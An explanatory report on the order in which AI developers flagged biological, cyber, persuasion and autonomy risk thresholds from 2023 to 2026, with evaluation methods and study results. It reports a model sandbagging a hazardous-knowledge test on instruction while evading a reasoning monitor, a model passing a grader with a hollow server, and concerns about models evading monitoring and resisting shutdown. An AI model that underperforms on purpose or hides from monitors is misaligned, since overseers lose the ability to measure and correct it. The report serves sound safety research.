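# The order in which frontier AI models neared danger thresholds in biology, cyber, persuasion and autonomy, 2023 to 2026

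## How developers judge that a model is near a dangerous threshold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Since 2023 these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and require stronger safeguards for models that have them. Each of these abilities is called a capability threshold. Developers test new models against their thresholds and publish the results, usually in a system card, a long technical document released with the model. A flag is a developer's announcement that a model has reached a threshold, may have reached one, or will be treated as though it had.

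By November 2026 developers had raised flags first for biological weapons, then for cyberattacks, then for automated AI research. The models may have acquired dangerous skills in that order. But developers make several judgement calls when deciding whether to raise a flag, so how much can be inferred about the models from the order depends on how the procedure works.

### Frameworks and their domains

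OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the first domain and includes harmful manipulation as a fourth. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun to rewrite its framework because its models are approaching or reaching levels that were hypothetical when most of it was written, in 2023.

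Developers assess each domain separately because a model that can rescue a failed virology experiment may be no use to a hacker, and a single danger score would hide that difference. The safeguards differ too. OpenAI has two thresholds in each domain, High and the more severe Critical. If a model is rated High in biology, the company must guard against malicious users before releasing it. If it is rated High in cyber, the company must also guard against the model itself during large-scale internal use, since a model that can break into other people's systems might also get past OpenAI's own monitoring. For AI self-improvement, a High rating requires only tighter security.

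OpenAI adds a danger to its list of tracked domains if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, tests must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe, out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody can yet measure does not qualify, so the list partly reflects what people know how to test. OpenAI keeps some other concerns, such as a model that copies itself and resists shutdown, on a separate research list. That list has no High or Critical levels, so no flag can appear there however much the models improve.

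### From a threat model to a decision

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where they would get stuck without AI. For its fairly concrete cyber threat model, Google's staff took more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final act. One or two specialists per attack estimated the cost of every phase, and the staff then estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Biology has no comparable record of past cases, and Google calls its estimates of biological harm highly uncertain.

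OpenAI's biological threat model at the High level concerns a novice with some basic technical training who wants to make a known agent. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September 2026, OpenAI hypothesises that a main obstacle for such a person is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what people learn at the bench and seldom write down). The biology tests for this threshold rest on that hypothesis.

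Developers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test a proxy, an ability close to the dangerous one that they can measure safely. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three ways of doing this. The cheapest is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has one specific skill that experts think an attacker lacks. In a threat simulation, testers carry out a long part of the scenario with harmless substitutes, and often compare people who have the model with people who do not. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift. Simulations are the most realistic method, but they are too expensive to run for every model.

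TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's tests, is a bottleneck assessment. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write out procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure had been published, they had to change several steps so that a model could not simply recall it from the web. The scientists then added realistic errors (such as poor homogenisation technique), described the failed result, and wrote questions about how to fix it. After an independent review, the set had 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve other PhD experts took the test to provide a human baseline.

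Developers then try to draw out of the model everything that a determined misuser could, a step called elicitation. Safety training can hide what a model knows, because a model that refuses a virology question scores no higher than one that does not know the answer. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. For tests of the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI reported results from a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual refusals. For the High tests, it used a cruder method, publishing both the plain score and a deliberate overestimate that counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of the total, so its percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

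For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an indicative threshold, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Google's nearest equivalent is the alert threshold, which is set to show when a model may soon reach one of its critical capability levels (CCLs), the company's name for capability thresholds. OpenAI's indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench is 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored 48.44%. The results of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High biological threshold are below.

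| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra, plain score | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

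OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above threshold, but it would be two if refusals on the tacit-knowledge test didn't count as correct answers. Counting them is defensible if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, though it means treating refusals as part of the evidence of the model's ability. The 36.4% figure is also imprecise. Among twelve people, the 80th percentile falls near the third-best score, so one or two different recruits could have moved it. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes strong models from one another, and is considering retiring it.

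Developers use test scores as one input to a judgement. OpenAI supplements the scores with what it calls deep dives: attempts by experts to extract dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and tests by outside organisations. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group weighs the results and the soundness of the tests, then finds that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or asks for more research. It also makes recommendations on safeguards and deployment to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Most frontier developers separate the people who assess models from those who build them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but the company that wants to release the model still makes the final decision.

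### Why a low score proves more than a high one

A low score on a well-chosen test is decent evidence of low risk. A novice must get past several obstacles to cause harm, and if the model cannot help with the one being tested, the novice stays stuck there, whatever else the model knows. A model that can help still leaves the novice with other obstacles, such as finding materials and a laboratory. Google makes this point about its multiple-choice biology questions, which cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. A high score therefore mostly means that the test can no longer show that risk is low, and the developer then has to add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a more realistic study.

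Even a full simulation leaves out some of what would stop a real attacker, because its organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and supplies. Google drew on early results from a randomised trial of this kind by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The trial used an older Gemini model than the one Google was assessing, a common problem because such studies are slow and models change quickly.

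A low score is reassuring only if the experts picked a real bottleneck. Even then, a person might use two models with different strengths to get past an obstacle that neither model could clear alone, and a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. Because better tools may reveal more capability, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

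The score must also reflect the model's full effort, which has become harder to check. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught under 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra underperformed on request, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the real assessments. OpenAI concluded that if the model did hold back, the company probably could not reliably catch it.

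### Approaching, cannot rule out, reached

Developers make three kinds of announcement that are easy to run together.

When a developer says its models are "approaching" a threshold, it expects them to reach it soon and starts on the safeguards early, even if no model has crossed it yet. OpenAI did this for biology in June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

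When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, it means that the tests that used to show a model to be safely below the threshold no longer do so. Google has made the phrase a formal designation. Its assessors add a safety margin for gaps in the threat models and tests, and if they still cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, Google applies safeguards accordingly. Such a finding is precautionary, and later evidence can confirm or overturn it. Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later concluded that it had not. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

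"Reached" is a positive finding, and the only one of the three that asserts a crossing.

Tentative findings about thresholds are easily restated as firm ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Axios kept the "may" in its coverage that day but called the finding a determination. Developers can be inconsistent too. OpenAI begins its assessment in the Astra system card by stating that the model reaches the High level in biology, but soon adds that it is treating the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies may yet change the conclusion. The second statement fits the evidence better. The difference hardly affects the choice of safeguards, since OpenAI applies the same ones in both cases, but it matters a great deal for establishing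 when models acquired an ability.

### What the date of a flag can show

A developer can detect that a model has crossed a threshold only when it assesses the model. OpenAI's framework requires tests before deployment. Google runs its early-warning tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. The ability arises earlier, during training or when someone finds a better way to use the model. If a flagged model really has crossed a threshold, it did so no later than the date of the flag, and the crossing may have happened at any time since the last sound assessment that found models below the threshold.

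The wait for a public conclusion can be short. OpenAI published its first conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, and by November 2026 its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that begin during research and continue through internal use, well before release. The wait can also be long, because developers and outsiders may interpret the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

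This affects any attempt to measure the lag between two domains. Write *c* for the date of a crossing, *f* for the date of its flag and *d* for the delay between them, so that *f* = *c* + *d*. For two domains,

*f*₂ − *f*₁ = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) + (*d*₂ − *d*₁).

The date on which a developer flags a danger threshold is the latest that models could have crossed it, but the gap between the flags in two domains does not bound the gap between the crossings. The two gaps are equal only if both flags were delayed by the same amount. A domain with slower or less sensitive tests will seem to lag even if models crossed both thresholds in the same week.

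A precautionary flag may have no actual crossing behind it, as with Deep Think, and a developer can even declare a threshold met ahead of time. Anthropic did so in a securities filing of 10 November 2026, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company had determined that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Yet in the system card for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. A flag based on a forecast can come before the crossing, so its date can't be treated as the latest possible date for the crossing.

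## First frameworks and first ratings, 2023 to August 2024

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. No developer had yet announced a model that needed the strong safeguards these documents described, so the companies had to guess which dangers would appear first. Those guesses influenced the order in which they later flagged dangers in their models.

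### Which dangers the developers chose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Claude 2 sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of autonomous replication, meaning the ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help.

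Anthropic's first work on misuse covered biological weapons, and it expected to develop cyber tests "in the near future". It already had a draft test for replication, designed with advice from ARC Evals (now METR). The draft had five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One task was to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent across poorly secured machines, and another was to break into a server through a flaw in how it queried its database. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and it met the threshold by passing half the tasks. Several of the tasks required hacking, so a jump in cyber skill might first have triggered a warning about replication.

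Anthropic said it had focused on the catastrophes it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. OpenAI later set a condition similar to the second, requiring that a tracked danger be measurable. Automated AI research appeared only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two". It activated ASL-3 safeguards twenty months later, in May 2025.

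OpenAI chose four risk domains before it finished its framework. Madry, who led the company's Preparedness team, listed them in a statement to the US Senate, and OpenAI also listed them in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit. They became the categories of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included both replication and AI research. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It acknowledged that it had grouped the risks partly for operational convenience and that its risk levels were speculative.

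OpenAI rated each category Low, Medium, High or Critical, and would release a model only if every rating was Medium or below after safeguards.

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allowed at almost no cost. A model rated Medium would help scammers and biased journalists, and one rated High could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI illustrated its procedure with two invented scenarios, neither involving biology, which later became the first domain to reach High. In one, a model reached High in persuasion, and in the other, a model was on course for Critical in cybersecurity within six months.

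Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 May 2024. The announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), described risks beyond those of present-day models. Staff identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and set each critical capability level at the minimum ability that a path required. The seven levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not persuasion. The company already tested models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks but listed those risks only as candidates for a later version. It planned to implement the framework by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize".

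| Danger | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Yes, first to get tests | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, two levels |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, tests to follow | Yes | Yes, two levels |
| Autonomous replication | Yes, at ASL-3 | Yes, within model autonomy | Yes, one level |
| Automated AI research | Tentatively, at ASL-4 | Yes, within model autonomy | Yes, two levels |
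| Persuasion | No | Yes | No |

All three companies included biology and cyber in their first frameworks, so the order in which the two were flagged can be checked across developers. Only OpenAI could give persuasion an early rating.

### Two studies of biological attack planning

The first sizeable experiments on any of these dangers were in biology. In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, each published an uplift study in which the comparison group had only the internet.

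OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The experts given access used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard model.

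Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks covering the stages of an attack: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant could piece together a complete recipe. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

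| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no gain in speed or originality. The gain in completeness may also be partly an artefact, because language models write long answers and people using a search engine do not always write down everything they find.

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction requires stronger evidence from each comparison, to guard against chance findings. There were fifty comparisons, covering five measures, five tasks and two groups. With twenty-five people per arm, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. If the correction covers all fifty comparisons, the effect has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection,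 which is very large. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed. It also noted that such corrections guard against false alarms rather than missed dangers.

The trial could therefore have detected a dramatic improvement in planning but could easily have missed a modest one. Sessions lasted at most five hours, and GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. The difference between experts and students is hard to interpret because the two groups used different versions of the model. Participants did no laboratory work, and no task involved inventing a new agent.

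RAND gave its participants much more time. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. Teams had up to seven weeks to plan an attack, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Some teams used only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts then judged whether the plans were biologically and operationally feasible.

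Plans made with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans made without one, according to a summary of RAND's results by AI CERTs, a certification company. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (*p* = 0.64). One model was associated with a gain of 0.12 points and the other with a loss of 0.56. RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

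According to DailyAI, no team produced a workable plan. That is reassuring about the models of 2023, but it means the scores compare only degrees of failure, and a model that removed one obstacle out of several might barely change them. AI CERTs reports that the highest score went to a team that specialised in getting around models' refusals. Refusals may have held the other teams back, though this one team could also have been lucky or skilled. RAND's researchers wanted any follow-up to use more models and participants and to reduce irrelevant variation, which would make the method more sensitive.

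OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats, whereas RAND concluded that the models it tested did not help. OpenAI suggested several reasons for the difference, including its unrestricted model, its larger sample and its use of individuals rather than teams. The results are still compatible, because neither study found a significant effect and variation between RAND's teams could have hidden a gain of less than one point on a ten-point scale.

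Neither result could show whether a model had crossed a threshold because, as OpenAI acknowledged, nobody had established how much uplift would be dangerous. OpenAI also learned that step-by-step protocols for dangerous agents were easier to find online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is still rare, it inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck. Its later troubleshooting tests for the High threshold follow from the same idea.

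### GPT-4o's scorecard

On 8 August 2024, after it had released the text version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first rating of a single model in all four of its categories. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives pre-safeguard ratings of borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. The overall rating was Medium because OpenAI took the highest of the four.

| Category | What Medium required | Selected GPT-4o results | Rating |
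| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | A large productivity gain for skilled attackers, such as halving the time on key tasks | Solved 19% of high-school, 0% of college and 1% of professional hacking challenges | Low |
| CBRN | Meaningfully better help for experts making a known threat | 69% on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Low |
| Persuasion | Content about as persuasive as typical human writing | Beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not overall | Borderline Medium |
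| Model autonomy | Reliable chains of actions that acquire resources, or well-specified coding tasks in a simple codebase | No successes in 100 replication trials | Low |

The scorecard puts persuasion ahead of the other three categories but does not rank those three. Persuasion's lead depends on how the levels were defined. To reach Medium in persuasion, a model had to match ordinary human writing, which is close to what language models learn to do in training. In cyber and CBRN, it had to make skilled people noticeably more capable. GPT-4o's higher rating in persuasion may therefore reflect a lower threshold rather than more advanced ability.

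OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cyber abilities on 172 challenges from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model often began sensibly but failed to change course when its first strategy did not work. This is good evidence that it could not carry out attacks alone, an ability that was part of the definition of High. But the test did not measure how much time the model could save a professional, which was the concern of the Medium definition, and a model that gets stuck when working alone can still save a professional a lot of time.

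OpenAI based the CBRN rating partly on a new trial with experts and novices, again designed with Gryphon Scientific. It also reported the 69% score on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, taking the most common of ten sampled answers to each question. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, had a lower plain score on a test of the same name two years later. Refusals, scoring rules and possibly the questions differed, so comparing scores from different years is not enough to show when a model crossed a threshold.

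GPT-4o was arguably closer to a Medium rating for autonomy than its Low rating suggests. It completed some of the steps needed for replication, such as logging into remote machines, but lost time to simple mistakes. A few runs passed OpenAI's automatic grader but failed when staff looked more closely. In one of them, GPT-4o had set up a server with the right interface but no language model behind it. It did better at coding, solving 95% of the problems in OpenAI's research coding interview at least once when given 100 attempts at each, and 19% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a set of real software faults, on a single attempt. Under the beta framework, competence at well-specified coding tasks in a simple codebase was enough for Medium, even without any ability to acquire resources. OpenAI could have defended a Medium rating on that basis, although one success in 100 attempts is a generous standard.

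Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4o. METR ran it on 86 long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether models might scheme against their overseers, thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. METR's finding supports the view that little had changed in autonomy since 2023, though it does not bear directly on where OpenAI drew the line between Low and Medium.

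These ratings are now out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 reasoning model to reach High in biology, two levels above GPT-4o's rating. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in its framework revision that year.

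## Persuasion, 2024 to 2026

Persuasion was the only domain in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above Low in August 2024. Eight months later, the company removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could hold back a release. Researchers did not publish the best evidence that models can out-persuade skilled people until after that change.

### What Medium meant in practice

OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion because of its text. The model's political articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional writing in three of twelve comparisons. An equally persuasive model would have won about half, so the result suggests that GPT-4o was somewhat less persuasive than the professionals, unless OpenAI counted only statistically clear wins. The result is still compatible with a Medium rating, which required a model only to match typical human writing.

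OpenAI tested the voice version separately, on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Participants either listened to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a human, or held a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured the change in their hypothetical party preferences. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the model's effects were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips). OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk Low.

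OpenAI used four persuasion tests for the o1 series, which are models trained to reason at length before answering. The *o3-mini System Card*, which covers a small model released in January 2025, describes the tests. Two compared the model's writing with people's, one using short political messages and the other using rebuttals to opinions posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The other two were simulated games in which the model tried to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money (MakeMePay) or trick it into saying a particular word (MakeMeSay). Success in these games is only indirect evidence of how well a model could manipulate a person.

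OpenAI had placed GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at the 38th percentile of human replies on the subreddit ChangeMyView. TechCrunch's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* quotes the company as placing GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. These scores were fairly close to the 95th percentile, which OpenAI regarded as clear superhuman performance. However, the newer reasoning models did no better than GPT-4o, and Reddit users are easier to outperform than professional persuaders.

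OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion because its arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics. It did not rate the model High because o3-mini did not outperform top human writers. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, a model at the still higher Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. By then persuasion was no longer the single highest-rated category, since OpenAI also rated o3-mini Medium for CBRN and model autonomy.

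### Why OpenAI stopped tracking it

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI reduced its tracked domains from four to three. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved parts of model autonomy to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework. The revision also introduced five criteria for tracked risks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet.

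Persuasion probably met OpenAI's plausibility criterion, since OpenAI had itself described in 2023 how a persuasive model could distort an election. It more likely fell short on severity. A scam or a slanted article harms a few people at a time, far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Persuasion could reach that scale through an election or a public panic, but other people would have to act on what they had been told, and opponents and journalists would have time to respond, so the harm would seldom be instantaneous. It might still be irremediable, because a country cannot easily rerun an election, and OpenAI requires only that the harm be one or the other.

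Whether persuasion was net new in April 2025 depends on whether a large drop in cost counts as new. OpenAI's models were about as persuasive as human writers, whom a campaign could have hired in 2021, but OpenAI had originally tracked persuasion because a model could do this work at almost no cost.

Later research helps OpenAI's case most on the measurability criterion. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven of the models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Among the five frontier models, the average was 0.00, though five models are too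 few for a precise estimate.

Part of the problem is that models refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, so it scored close to zero on both. But it was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when asked to defend a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

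OpenAI could avoid much of this by testing versions that almost never refuse. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refused and empty attempts, average agreement between the tests rose only to 0.34. That figure still includes indirect refusals like GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it may understate agreement on fully compliant models. Even so, a developer choosing one or two cheap tests before a release could get almost any ranking of the leading models. Experiments on people are sounder but take months.

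Under the old framework, OpenAI could not have released a model that was still High in persuasion after safeguards. Removing persuasion from the framework ended that restriction. OpenAI pointed instead to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and to investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations. These are sensible measures against misuse that OpenAI can see on its own products, but none specifies a level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first assessment under the new rules, found that the models did not reach High in any of the three tracked categories, which no longer included persuasion.

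In May 2025, weeks after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), about a study that found language models more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. He listed persuasion beyond human ability among several once-academic worries that had "materialized in production systems". Clark was not writing about OpenAI's framework, and Anthropic had also left persuasion out of its own first framework. But if models were already more persuasive than paid humans, the argument that persuasion was nothing new was weakening.

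### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 22 September 2025). The CCL built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" among the people who interact with it in certain high-stakes settings, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow.

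This definition is demanding because it requires a change in behaviour as well as opinions, a high-stakes setting and severe expected harm. It also leaves a lot to judgement, since it gives no figure for a substantial change and does not say which contexts are high-stakes.

In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind labelled its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and said research on manipulation as a severe risk was at an early stage. The company shares some of the doubts that probably led OpenAI to drop persuasion. It expects harm from manipulation to unfold more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It used those points to argue against costly security measures, but it kept the threshold and recommended the same security level as for its biological and cyber thresholds. That level is meant to protect a model's weights (the numbers that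 make it work) from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

In the same revision, Google DeepMind introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, so an alert threshold is the only formal warning before the manipulation CCL. If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the CCL and that the risk is acceptable, the company may simply revise the threshold.

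### How persuasive the models are

Early experiments mostly compared single pieces of writing. Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, a study with 3,832 participants, compared arguments of about 250 words that people and models wrote for the same claims. This design doesn't measure how persuasive a chatbot can be in conversation, where it can answer each doubt as it comes up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of persuasion in conversation. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models) and other institutions first released the study in June 2026. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position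 from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the best amateurs, and recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

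| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement over control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted the listener's view, and check what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI average.

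Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But that is a correlation between group averages, and the restriction changed both length and speed, so it is not certain that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive.

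Worryingly, the claims did not need to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what it told them was false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

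Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test this.

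The results come from text conversations between strangers, with people who had signed up for paid surveys. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that persuasion in the institute's own experiments worked best in long, information-dense discussions, which people may not choose to have outside a study. The institute expects that further gains may come more from post-training, the tuning of a model after its main training run, than from larger models.

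### Whether a flag went missing

OpenAI did not rate o3-mini High for persuasion because the model did not outperform top human writers. Debating by text is a different skill from writing an essay, but by that reasoning the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, would have been hard to rate below High. The old framework also described a High model as one that could dramatically affect elections, and the evidence for that is much weaker. A lasting shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale does not mean that 1.9% of votes would change, and a campaign would first have to get voters into long conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI might have given a model a High rating if it had kept the persuasion category, but the experiments do not show that it would have had to.

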